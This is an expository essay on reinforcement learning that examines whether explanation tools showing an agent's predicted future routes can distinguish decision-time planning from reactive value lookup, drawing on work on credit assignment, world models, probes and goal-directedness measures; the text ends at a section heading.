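# Whether explanations of an agent's imagined futures can tell planning from reacting

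## Agents, delayed reward and predicted futures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and in many tasks it is zero nearly all the time. Trained agents are often large neural networks whose inner workings nobody can read directly, so researchers build tools to explain their behaviour. Some of these tools explain an action by showing the states the agent will probably reach or the route it will probably follow. People explain themselves in much the same way. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) cites an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that around 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour appeal to intentions.

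Suppose an agent stands in a corridor beside an alcove that holds a coin worth 1 point. A chest worth 10 points is twelve steps further on, at the end of the corridor. Taking either one ends the attempt. Once the agent passes the alcove, it can only move forward. After training, the agent walks past the coin every time. An observer runs an explanation tool as the agent passes, and the tool draws a line down the corridor to the chest, labelled as the route the agent expects to take. The line is accurate, since the agent does go there. Does the line show that the agent planned, meaning that it formed possible courses of action, evaluated their predicted results and acted on the evaluation?

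The agent may have planned. But it could equally be reactive, with a learned response for each spot in the corridor ("forward" at the alcove, "forward" one step later) and no comparison of futures when it acts. The drawing would look the same in both cases.

Real tools produce drawings of this sort. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) presents one for a traffic-light controller. The tool samples actions from the controller, feeds them to a traffic simulator, samples again from the resulting state, and presents the most frequent branch as what the agent is likely to do next. *TalkToAgent* (2025) also uses a simulation model to generate the most probable trajectory after an action, partly because this doesn't require retraining the agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups such methods under "expected outcomes", along with methods that report the probability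 of reaching some state, such as the agent's goal, in eight steps. From here on, an *imagined future* is any description of what may follow an action that somebody offers as the agent's own expectation, whether it comes from a computation inside the agent or a simulator the agent has never used.

### States, actions and policies

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states (here, positions in the corridor), a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Each move in the corridor has only one possible result, but the formalism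 also covers tasks that involve chance, such as card games and driving in traffic.

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation, usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A policy can be a lookup table or a neural network, and it can include a long search through possible futures. The definition specifies only the input and output, so an observer who knows which action the agent picks in every cell of the corridor still doesn't know whether it compared possible futures before picking.

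The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much late reward counts. An agent tries to maximise its expected *return*, the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. At the alcove, the coin is worth 1 because the agent gets it at once. The agent reaches the chest on the twelfth move, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the chest is worth $0.9^{11} \times 10 \approx 3.14$, and walking on is the better choice. With $\gamma = 0.8$ the chest is worth only about 0.86, and the agent should take the coin. The break-even point is near 0.81. A designer can make an agent *far-sighted*, meaning that it favours late reward, by changing this single number, without giving it any means of planning.

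### How late reward reaches an early action

Many agents choose by means of *action values*, or Q-values. The value of action $a$ in state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is the average discounted reward that follows if the agent takes $a$ now and keeps to $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots \;\big|\; s, a\,\big]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for taking $a$ in $s$, $r_2$ is the reward for the next action, and so on. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the randomness in both the world and the policy. An agent has only estimates of the true values, but if they are good, it can act well by picking the action with the highest estimate. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as turning a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the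 present.

*Q-learning* is the classic method for learning the estimates. After each move the agent adjusts one entry:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much the entry changes. The term in brackets, called the temporal-difference error, is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one. The better-informed estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

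Suppose every entry starts at zero and $\alpha = 1$, so that each update replaces the old entry outright. On the first walk to the chest, the first eleven moves change nothing, because they earn no reward and lead to cells whose entries are also zero. The twelfth move earns a reward of 10, so its entry becomes 10. On the second walk, the eleventh move leads to a cell whose best entry is 10, so its own entry becomes $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. On the third walk, the tenth move's entry becomes 8.1. The entry for "forward" at the alcove rises from zero only on the twelfth walk, when it becomes 3.14 and overtakes the coin's 1. Until then, the agent reaches the chest only because it sometimes explores during training by picking an action at random. From then on, it walks past the coin whenever it follows its estimates.

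The distant chest now determines the agent's choice at the alcove, even though the agent never considered the path along the corridor. Information about the chest moved back one cell per walk, and the trained agent acts by looking up two numbers and taking the larger. The value 3.14 doesn't record the route to the reward, so a prize of 3.14 one step past the alcove would have produced the same entry. To supply this missing information, Yau and colleagues have the agent learn a second table, a belief map, of the states it expects to visit.

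Larger agents replace the table with a neural network but keep the same principle. Some store no action values. In *actor-critic* methods, an actor outputs action probabilities and a critic estimates how much reward lies ahead. When an outcome is better than the critic estimated, training makes the action just taken more probable. Delayed reward thus changes the action probabilities directly, and the trained actor can choose actions without using any value estimates.

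### Sparse and delayed reward

The corridor is an easy task. In harder ones, an agent may act for hundreds of steps before it gets any feedback on how it is doing. Pignatelli and colleagues separate two reasons for this that people often confuse.

Reward is *delayed* when many steps lie between a decisive action and its outcome. In the key-to-door task, for example, the agent must first pick up a key to later open a door with a reward behind it. The key is worthless unless the right actions follow. Delay can also occur when the later actions hardly matter, as in the corridor, where nothing is left to decide after the alcove. The difficulty there is ignoring everything between the decision and the reward. Most learning methods assign credit by closeness in time, so they tend to reinforce whatever the agent did just before the reward, even if an early choice determined the outcome.

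Reward is *sparse* when actions rarely make any difference to the outcome. Chance may swamp the agent's choices, or only a few states or one exact sequence of moves may reach the goal. Pignatelli and colleagues use a formal measure, on which a task is $\varepsilon$-information-sparse if

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\pi(Z \mid s,a)\,\|\,P_\pi(Z \mid s)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

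where $Z$ is the return and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. In words: whatever policy the agent follows, finding out which action it took barely changes the forecast of its return, on average.

Delayed reward slows learning, and it also gives an observer less evidence of what an agent is trying to do. If a robot earned a point for every metre forward, an observer could compare its movements with its rewards and make a fair guess at its goal. In the key-to-door task, an agent may carry the key through several rooms with zero reward at each step, so the rewards don't help the observer tell a purposeful detour from aimless drift. The agent may have taken the key in order to open the door, or it may pick up any key it meets because picking up keys came before reward in training, and its behaviour is consistent with both explanations.

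A single success is even weaker evidence. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that the same behaviour can come from luck during exploration or from accurate credit assignment (the learned association of actions with their distant results). They call the latter informed decision-making, based on an ability to forecast the effects of an action. This ability need not involve planning, because the forecast can be one stored number, like the 3.14 at the alcove.

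Researchers are still working on this problem in 2026. *SpikeCredit* (2026) treats sparse reward as a fundamental challenge for long tasks and addresses it with artificial spiking neurons whose slowly changing internal states keep a trace of earlier events until the outcome arrives. Language models that act as agents face the problem too. *SIPO* (2026) concerns search agents that answer a question through a series of reasoning segments and calls to a search tool. Their reward depends only on the final answer, so a query along the way earns no immediate reward, whether or not it was useful.

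One remedy is to compare alternative continuations during training. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a scheme in which the trainer samples $M$ complete attempts at a task, then returns to intermediate turns and samples $N$ new continuations per attempt, giving $M(N+1)$ final rewards. A continuation takes roughly half as much compute as a full attempt because it starts partway through, so 4 attempts with 3 branches each yield 16 outcomes for about the compute of 10 full attempts. If the branches from one turn mostly end well, that turn deserves credit. The training procedure therefore compares possible futures. The trained model is more likely to produce turns that led to good answers, but this doesn't show whether it also weighs alternatives while it searches.

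### World models, rollouts, probes and interventions

Four further terms recur in attempts to settle such questions.

A *world model* is a learned predictor of what happens next, given a situation and an action. In the corridor, it would take "beside the alcove, forward" and return "one cell further on, no reward". A simulator does the same job, but people usually write it by hand. An agent can use a world model to choose its actions, but the existence of one is little evidence that the agent uses it. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024, *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*) trained world models alongside agents that did not use them, purely to help an outside predictor predict how those agents would behave.

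Running a world model or simulator forward for several steps produces a *rollout*, a sequence of future situations and actions, often with predicted rewards attached. A planning agent may generate rollouts in order to choose. A researcher can generate equally convincing ones for an agent that does nothing of the kind, by asking the policy for an action, asking the model for the result, and repeating. (Papers on training language models also use "rollout" for a complete recorded attempt at a task, which is a different thing.)

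A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. One could record the activity of many corridor agents at the alcove, label each recording with the prize the agent went on to take, and test whether the probe classifies new cases correctly. Success would show that the activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it or that it amounts to a plan. Chung and colleagues faced this ambiguity with predictors larger than a typical probe. Access to hidden activity moderately improved the predictors' forecasts of the next five actions for two agents that had no world model. The researchers suggested that the activity might store plans or might just encode the present situation in a form that is easier to learn from, and they left the question to later work.

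An *intervention* changes the network's internal activity to see whether behaviour changes with it. If a probe decodes "chest" from a pattern in the network, a researcher can replace that pattern with the one that normally accompanies "coin" and see whether the agent turns into the alcove. If it does, the pattern plays a part in the choice. The pattern could still be a simple trigger for the next move, so researchers also have to check what else changes and how far ahead.

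### Why the difference matters

If someone empties the chest, the Q-learning agent described above walks to it and finds nothing, and its entry for the last move drops to zero. The entry at the alcove is still 3.14, so on the next attempt the agent walks past the coin again. The correction moves back one cell per walk, as the original reward did, so the agent makes twelve fruitless trips before it takes the coin. A planner whose world model registers the empty chest can take the coin on the next attempt, though one with an outdated model will keep walking to the chest. The two agents can therefore behave very differently once the chest is empty, even after behaving identically while it was full.

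This matters to anyone who needs to predict what an agent will do. Chung and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that might run a red light to save travel time, where advance warning would leave time to intervene. A route drawn under ordinary conditions may forecast ordinary driving well. When a road closes, the forecast depends on whether the car can plan a new route or has only stored responses suited to the old one.

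Yau and colleagues' intended use is debugging, where the repair depends on the fault. If an agent acts on outdated stored values, it needs more experience of the changed situation. If it plans with a faulty world model, an engineer can correct the model without changing the rest of the agent.

Whether the agent planned or reacted matters a little more when a person acts on the explanation. In Gozlan and Goldman's traffic setting, the agent recommends an action and a human operator decides whether to follow or override it. During an unusual jam, the operator may see a drawing of the queue clearing after the recommended change of lights. If the agent compared the options for this jam, its recommendation gives the operator some information about them. But if it is repeating a response that worked in normal traffic, the forecast in the drawing comes from the simulator, and the operator should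 trust it only as far as the simulator is reliable.

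## What separates planning from reacting

An agent that walks past a coin towards a distant chest may have planned, or it may have looked up two stored numbers. The difference is easier to examine in a smaller task, where an agent stands at a fork. Turning left immediately gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Turning right gives no reward, and the agent can then only move forward. It receives nothing for the next two moves and 10 for the third. The 10 arrives on the fourth action, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$ at the fork.

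A one-step agent at the fork stores only the immediate reward for each action, so it compares 1 with 0 and goes left. A searching agent has a world model of the fork. It runs the model down both branches, adds up the discounted rewards, compares 1 with 7.29 and goes right. A table agent has learned the fork's two action values, 1 and 7.29, by Q-learning, so it also goes right. It has no world model and, like the agent in the corridor, no record of the route.

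### Three properties that come apart

The searching agent and the table agent are both far-sighted, since they give up an immediate 1 for a later 10. The search itself doesn't make an agent far-sighted. With a discount factor of 0.4 the distant 10 is worth only 0.64, so the searching agent would run exactly the same search and go left. It would be a short-sighted planner. (The two branches are equally good when the factor is about 0.46.)

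An agent is goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it pursues some goal. All the agents so far are goal-directed, even the one-step agent, which an observer could describe as pursuing the quickest reward available. A planner, however, may not be goal-directed. Suppose the searching agent's world model is so bad that on each attempt it places the 10 behind the left or the right turn at random. The agent still forms courses of action, evaluates them and acts on the result, but it turns left half the time, and an observer couldn't predict its turns better than chance by supposing that it pursues any goal.

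Published definitions often treat these properties as one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for judging AI agents, reproduces a scale of purposefulness whose lowest level is "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive." The table agent is purely reactive, yet it heads for the 10 as steadily as the searching agent does. A system at the next level can restate its goals but is easily redirected, whereas the table agent is hard to redirect even though it can't restate anything.

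Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, link all three properties. They count a policy as more goal-directed the more it resembles a near-optimal policy for some reward function, especially a sparse one that rewards only a few states. They expect policies for sparse rewards to be far-sighted, and they suggest that a goal-directed policy probably has to select actions internally by their consequences. Their first experiment gives good reason to doubt the last claim. They generated 10,000 small decision processes with ten states and four actions each, computed optimal policies for half of them, and trained a classifier to tell these from random policies. An optimal policy for ten states can be a list of ten actions. The solver considered consequences when it computed the policy, but an agent can follow the policy just by looking up the action for each state.

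Psychologists use "goal-directed" in a narrower sense. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that psychologists contrast goal-directed behaviour, in which an agent selects actions according to their outcomes, with habitual behaviour, which is automatic and hardly changes when the goal loses its value. The psychological sense is thus much closer to planning, and a table agent's behaviour would count as habitual. This report uses the looser, behavioural sense.

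### Planning in training and planning at the moment of choice

Reinforcement learning researchers also use the word "planning" for two activities. In *decision-time planning*, the agent works out what might follow from its options in the current situation, then picks an action. In *background planning*, the agent uses a world model during training to improve a policy or a table of values, which it later consults without further simulation. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) explicitly limit the word to decision-time planning in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

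The table agent at the fork could have learned its values through background planning. Suppose the agent learns as in the corridor and has walked the right branch once. The last move's entry is now 10 and the others are still zero. If the agent learns only from real experience, it needs three more walks to carry the value back to the fork. If it also has a world model that has recorded the walk, it can replay the route backwards between attempts, and the entries become 9, 8.1 and 7.29 without another real step. By the next attempt, the agent has already used a model to work out what the right turn is worth, so at the fork it only looks up the value.

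The statement "The agent worked out that turning right leads to 10" is therefore true of this agent if it refers to training. But at the fork the agent has no representation of the route, so a tool that draws the route there has to reconstruct it from another source.

The two kinds of planning suit different tasks. Searching at the moment of choice lets an agent focus on its current situation, which helps in chess, where a player rarely meets the same position twice and has minutes to think. A controller that must respond in milliseconds does better with a policy prepared in advance. Many systems combine the two by searching a few steps ahead and using stored values to judge the positions where the search stops.

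Such combinations make the difference between planning and reacting a matter of degree. An agent might have a one-step world model and a stored value for each cell. At the fork it predicts that a right turn leads to the first cell of the corridor, reads that cell's value of 8.1, discounts it to 7.29 and turns right. It has formed and evaluated courses of action, but only one action long, and its estimate of everything after that action comes from the stored value. So it is often more useful to ask how much of the distant future an agent works out when it chooses, and how much it looks up.

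### Why actions in an unchanged environment can't settle it

The searching agent and the table agent behave identically at the fork. This holds for any two agents with the same policy, however long and complicated the task. Let a trajectory $\tau$ be the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt. If the agent follows policy $\pi$, the probability of $\tau$ is

$$P_\pi(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

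where $p(s_0)$ is the probability of the starting state. The starting state and the transitions depend only on the environment. The agent contributes only the terms $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, and if two agents have the same policy, these terms are equal. The products are then equal too, for every trajectory, and so is anything an observer could calculate from trajectories, such as average reward or the chance of reaching a goal within eight steps.

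More data doesn't help. An observer who thinks it 50% likely that the agent searches, and then watches it turn right a million times, should still think it 50% likely, because both hypotheses predicted those turns equally well. A tool that builds explanations by querying the policy and running a simulator has the same problem. It receives identical answers from both agents, so it produces identical explanations.

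The argument applies only to agents whose policies match in every situation they can reach, and to observers who see only states and actions. An observer who also timed the agents might notice that the searching agent takes longer. Large tasks also rule out the simplest alternative to planning, a table with a separate learned entry for each situation. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ positions, too many for any agent that plays it well to have an entry for each. But a neural network can generalise from the positions it has seen, so its learned responses may cover new ones without any search. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that solved puzzles it had never seen and did better when given extra time, but they still considered complex learned heuristics a possible explanation until they had looked inside the network.

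An observer can learn more by giving the agent many different goals. Suppose an agent takes a goal as input and fails at no more than a fixed rate $\delta$ on every compound goal up to a certain complexity. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that the agent's policy alone then determines a model of the environment's transition probabilities, with bounded error.

The proof shows how to extract the model. To estimate the probability the agent assigns to reaching $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, an experimenter gives it a goal with two alternatives. The agent can take action $a$ first and then see that transition at most $k$ times in $n$ tries, or take another action $b$ first and then see it more than $k$ times. Its first action reveals which outcome its policy treats as more likely. The experimenter repeats the offer with larger values of $k$ until the choice changes.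 If the true probability is 0.7 and $n$ is 10, a perfect agent switches from $b$ to $a$ when $k$ reaches 7. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this line of work to agents that cannot see the whole state, and to policies that depend on history and may pick actions at random.

This is evidence that the policy carries information about the environment, and requiring success at many goals makes crude habits a less plausible explanation. But it isn't evidence that the agent plans when it chooses an action. The experimenter recovers the model from the policy, so a lookup table storing the policy's answer for every pair of state and goal would yield the same model.

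### Scoring goal-directedness

Behaviour might still reveal how goal-directed an agent is, even if it can't reveal planning. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for this called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that attributing goals to a system is justified when doing so helps to predict what the system does.

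To compute it, the researcher first picks a utility function $U$, a candidate for what the agent is trying to maximise. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, the researcher takes the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a family $\Pi_U$ of imaginary agents with the same goal and every level of competence, and with no other assumptions about how they behave. The researcher then finds the member of the family that best predicts the real agent's actions, and measures how much better it predicts them than a uniform guess does:

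$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ ranges over the agent's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the agent can observe when it makes decision $D$, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options it has for that decision.

In the standard example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best predictor in the family is the imaginary mouse that also does so 80% of the time. It assigns the real mouse's moves an average log probability of $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 \approx -0.50$. A uniform guess gets $\log \frac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$, so the score, which is the difference between the two, is 0.19. A mouse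 that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

The fork is the agent's only real decision, because afterwards it can only move forward. With discounted reward as the utility, the searching agent and the table agent both always turn right, and each scores 0.69. The formula doesn't include how an agent arrived at its action. MacDermott and colleagues prove that any policy which is uniquely optimal for a utility function gets the maximum score, so a stored table can look perfectly goal-directed.

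The one-step agent, which always turns left, also scores 0.69. An agent that reliably gets the worst result is as predictable as one that reliably gets the best, and because the score has no sign, both count as equally "goal-directed". MacDermott and colleagues point out that worse-than-random policies could get a negative score instead, which would put the one-step agent at −0.69.

Another of their theorems matters more for explanations that show a distant reward. An intermediate result screens off the agent's decisions from a later result if an observer who knows the intermediate result learns nothing more about the later one from the decisions. In that case, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the later one. At the fork, being in the first cell on the right screens off the turn from collecting the 10. The agent therefore scores at least as high for being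 in that cell as for collecting the 10, so a high score for collecting the 10 can't show that the agent cares about anything beyond the next cell.

The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve by accident. In a grid world with a cliff and a gusty wind, MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy for each version. The score for the task's own reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. With a wider goal, more policies do well, so success is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation.

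Everitt and colleagues object that measures of this kind mix up goal-directedness with competence. A clumsy agent that tries hard may score below a skilled one that hardly tries. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and compare what an agent achieves with what it could achieve:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{r_{\text{agent}} - r_{\text{random}}}{r_{\text{best}} - r_{\text{random}}}$$

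Here $r_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's average total reward, $r_{\text{random}}$ is the average for acting at random, and $r_{\text{best}}$ is the highest average that any policy within the agent's capabilities could earn. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the agent's towers average 17 cm, and it could average 18 cm by making full use of its measuring skill. Its score is 2/3. If the agent measured so badly that 17 cm was the best average it could reach, the same towers would give it a score of 1.

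Everitt and colleagues estimated language models' capabilities by giving them the parts of a task separately. A model could measure a block's height any number of times, but each reading was noisy. The researchers recorded the model's errors when its only task was to estimate one block's height. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well while building. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of the simulated results. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a worse arrangement than it could have.

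This measure does better on the one-step agent. If the agent is capable of every policy at the fork, random turning earns $(1 + 7.29)/2 \approx 4.15$ on average, and always turning left scores −1. But the searching agent and the table agent both score 1, because the formula uses only the rewards they obtain. Everitt and colleagues had a similar problem in a side test that counted how many readings a model took before it gave up. Weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop of requesting readings, which the count couldn't distinguish from deliberate persistence.

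### Is there a fact about what an agent's goal is?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On this view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Their main argument concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may want it now or by tomorrow. Each description supports a different utility function, and several of these may fit the mouse's behaviour equally well. The theorem about intermediate results is a precise case of this problem. "Reach the next cell" and "collect the 10" describe the same turn, and the more distant goal can't score higher.

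A second argument is that results depend on the modelling framework. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, every policy is optimal for ending up there, and whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole depends on how the researcher sets up the model. If there is a second mouse, each mouse's best move depends on the other's. This creates loops that the basic framework doesn't allow, so the researcher must also add assumptions about whether the mice cooperate or compete.

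Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside an agent won't settle what its goal is, because different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against reading goals from a network's activity, since the classifier was given only weights. Xu and Rivera used activity instead. Their classifier could tell language models that had received feedback on one word fragment per text from models that had received it on every fragment, even on a new set of problems. But this doesn't show much about goals either, because the classifier may have picked up a trace of how the models were trained.

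Defenders of measurement have a good reply to the objection that the score isn't objective. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score depends on the choice of variables and measures the evidence those variables provide. The score is therefore relative to a description, but anyone who uses the same utility function, decisions and environment for the 80% mouse will get 0.19. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to treating the measures as useful heuristics, as long as researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a high score justifies naming *the* goal of the agent, and on that point the objection seems right.

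Defenders can also cite Everitt and colleagues, who found that models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks and in a further test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. They take this as a sign that goal-directedness belongs to the model and not just to the task. This is some evidence, but every task involved stacking or measuring blocks, and they say that establishing the measure would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

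The most recent reply is to judge an agent by its own picture of the world. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI language model, to find its way through grid mazes. They trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity and checked the model's moves against both the real maze and the reconstructed one. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct in the reconstructed one. Such moves may reflect a mistaken map, so they don't show that the model had stopped pursuing the goal.

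This partly answers the objection, since the standard of success now comes partly from the agent. But the reconstructed maze explained the moves less well overall, with about 83% of them optimal in that maze and 87% in the real one. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because they forced the probe to give one cell for the agent and one for the goal, when the model's own representation was blurred. They also found that the model fetched a useless key in 17% of mazes that contained a key but no door. Perhaps its goal was the exit and the key distracted it, or perhaps training had given it some preference for keys. This ambiguity is an example, in a real system, of the problem of how finely to describe a goal.

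This objection applies less to questions about planning, because planning is a process. A programmer can read the searching agent's code and see that it runs a world model before each turn, however anyone describes its goal. But the point about different implementations still applies to neural networks. A network could plan in a form that nobody thought to look for, so a probe that fails to find one kind of plan doesn't rule out others.

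### Three conditions for planning

For their study of a network with no explicit world model, Bush and colleagues needed a definition of planning that didn't require one. They take a plan to be a sequence of possible future actions, and say that an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

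The definition doesn't depend on how the agent predicts the consequences. Bush and colleagues cite a similar definition from neuroscience, in which planning means choosing actions according to how desirable their outcomes are.

The table agent does not count as planning because it never forms a sequence of actions. Its value of 7.29 is for a single action and was in the table before the agent arrived. That value is a prediction of consequences of a sort, and it influences the turn, which is perhaps why people are tempted to say that such an agent "looks ahead".

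Other reactive agents come closer to planning. Suppose training has left an agent with a fixed recording, "right, forward, forward, forward", which it retrieves at the fork and then follows. This sequence of future actions controls the agent's behaviour, but the agent doesn't evaluate anything. The recording is a harder case than the table because a tool that could read the agent's internal activity would find a complete route to the 10.

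If the table agent were given a world model that simulated both branches, scored them and displayed the results to a human supervisor, the whole system would form and evaluate plans, but the table would still determine which way the agent turned. Without the model, the agent would go right as before. The world models that Chung and colleagues trained were similar in that they were meant for an outside predictor.

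The third condition is slightly too loose. An agent might form several routes, score them all, and then follow whichever it formed first. It meets all three conditions as worded, because its plans influence its action, but its scores don't affect which route it takes. Under the definition used here, this agent isn't planning, because it doesn't act on its evaluation.

Each condition needs different evidence. To show that a network forms plans, Bush and colleagues look for internal representations of the agent's future actions or their likely effects. If the agent evaluates its plans, it should avoid or improve bad ones. Showing that plans influence the agent's behavior requires intervening on the plans themselves.

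### From a distant reward to a plan

Suppose that an explanation tool shows the 10 at the end of the right branch when an agent is at the fork. Inferring that the agent planned is natural, but leaves most of the required premises unstated. Three concern forming a plan. The displayed future must be the agent's own, must be present when the agent chooses, and must be a course of action. Evaluation and influence each add another premise.

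1. *The future comes from the agent.* A simulator can supply the whole route for the table agent, which has only the number 7.29. The picture may be an excellent forecast and still contain nothing that the agent represents.

2. *The agent had it at the moment of choice.* An agent that replayed the route in a world model during training did once compute it. By the time it reaches the fork, only the resulting value may be left. A tool can also produce a route after the action, by asking the agent questions that it never considered when it chose.

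3. *It is a course of action.* A display of the states that an agent expects to visit may average over many possible futures. Even if it includes the 10, it need not contain any sequence of actions that the agent could follow to get there.

4. *The agent evaluated that course by its predicted results.* The agent with the recording fails here. A picture of the chosen route alone gives no sign of evaluation. A picture of a rejected route with a lower predicted reward would be better evidence, provided that it also came from the agent.

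5. *The evaluation affected the action.* The screen attached to the table agent shows real plans with real scores, and they have no effect on the turn. A picture can't establish this premise, however detailed it is. Someone has to alter the evaluation, or what it depends on, and watch what the agent does. Changing the reward at the fork is one way to do this.

Without these premises, the display supports only the conclusion that the agent is far-sighted, and only if the display is accurate and the agent could have had the 1. The second condition is needed because an agent that turns right when the left branch is blocked hasn't given anything up.

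A false premise also doesn't show that the agent was reactive. Suppose a tool ignored the searching agent's search and drew the route with an outside simulator. The first premise would be false, but the tool would still reach the right conclusion by luck, because the agent did plan its turn.

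## Futures read from an agent's value estimates

The table agent goes right at the fork because that move has a value of 7.29, but this number does not record the reward of 10 it comes from or the moves that lead to that reward. Researchers have developed two main ways to recover this information. *Belief maps* show which states a value depends on, and *temporal reward decomposition* shows when the agent expects its rewards. Both can produce a detailed description of the future for an agent that does no lookahead when it acts.

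### What a value leaves out

Yau and colleagues first prove that a value alone is not enough to determine the route an agent expects to take. In their example, an agent makes two moves, without discounting. The first move takes it to an upper or a lower room and earns nothing. Each room has two exits, one worth 2 and one worth 1. The agent can collect 2 through either room, so after training it values both first moves, and the starting position, at 2. The starting value alone therefore doesn't reveal which room the agent expects to pass through.

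This also means we can't predict an agent's route from the routes of earlier agents with similar values, because two agents with identical values can break the tie in opposite ways.

Yau and colleagues state the theorem for any task with more than one optimal policy, and conclude that an explanation of this kind can't be added after ordinary training. Their proof is a single counterexample, so it shows only that no method works in general if its only input is the value. An observer with the agent's whole table could see that it takes the exit worth 2 from either room. With a map of the rooms and the agent's rule for breaking ties as well, the observer could trace the entire route. The theorem also doesn't apply to records of a network's internal activity, such as those Chung and colleagues gave to their predictors.

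Later work has examined how much a full set of values gives away. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranges the equation that links a value to the next one. If each action has only one possible result, then

$$V(s') = \frac{Q(s,a) - r(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. An observer who knows the reward and the discount factor can work out the right-hand side and look for a state with that value. In the two-room example this fails, because both rooms are worth 2. Suppose instead that the better exit in the lower room pays 3 and the discount factor is 0.9. The first moves are then worth 1.8 and 2.7. Dividing by 0.9 gives 2 and 3, and each number matches exactly one room.

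In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) take this much further. Their method, P-learning, starts with a guess at the environment's transitions and adjusts it until it is consistent with the agent's values, policy and rewards. They prove that in a finite task without chance, the values for a single goal determine every transition for almost any choice of rewards. Ties like the one between the two rooms are exceptions, and tiny random changes to the rewards would break them. When chance affects the transitions, the guarantee generally requires values for at least as many goals as there are states.

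In practice, far fewer goals were often enough. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four fingertip positions. The learned values were rough, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the recovered world model had an error of only about 0.0001. New policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal on goals the agents had never pursued, such as reaching a particular joint velocity.

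So the theorem leaves a lot of room for explanations after training, but P-learning doesn't turn a Q-learner into a planner. The researchers extracted the model and did the planning inside it. The agent kept picking the action with the highest value, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it ever used its values to work out where an action would lead.

### Learning the route alongside the value

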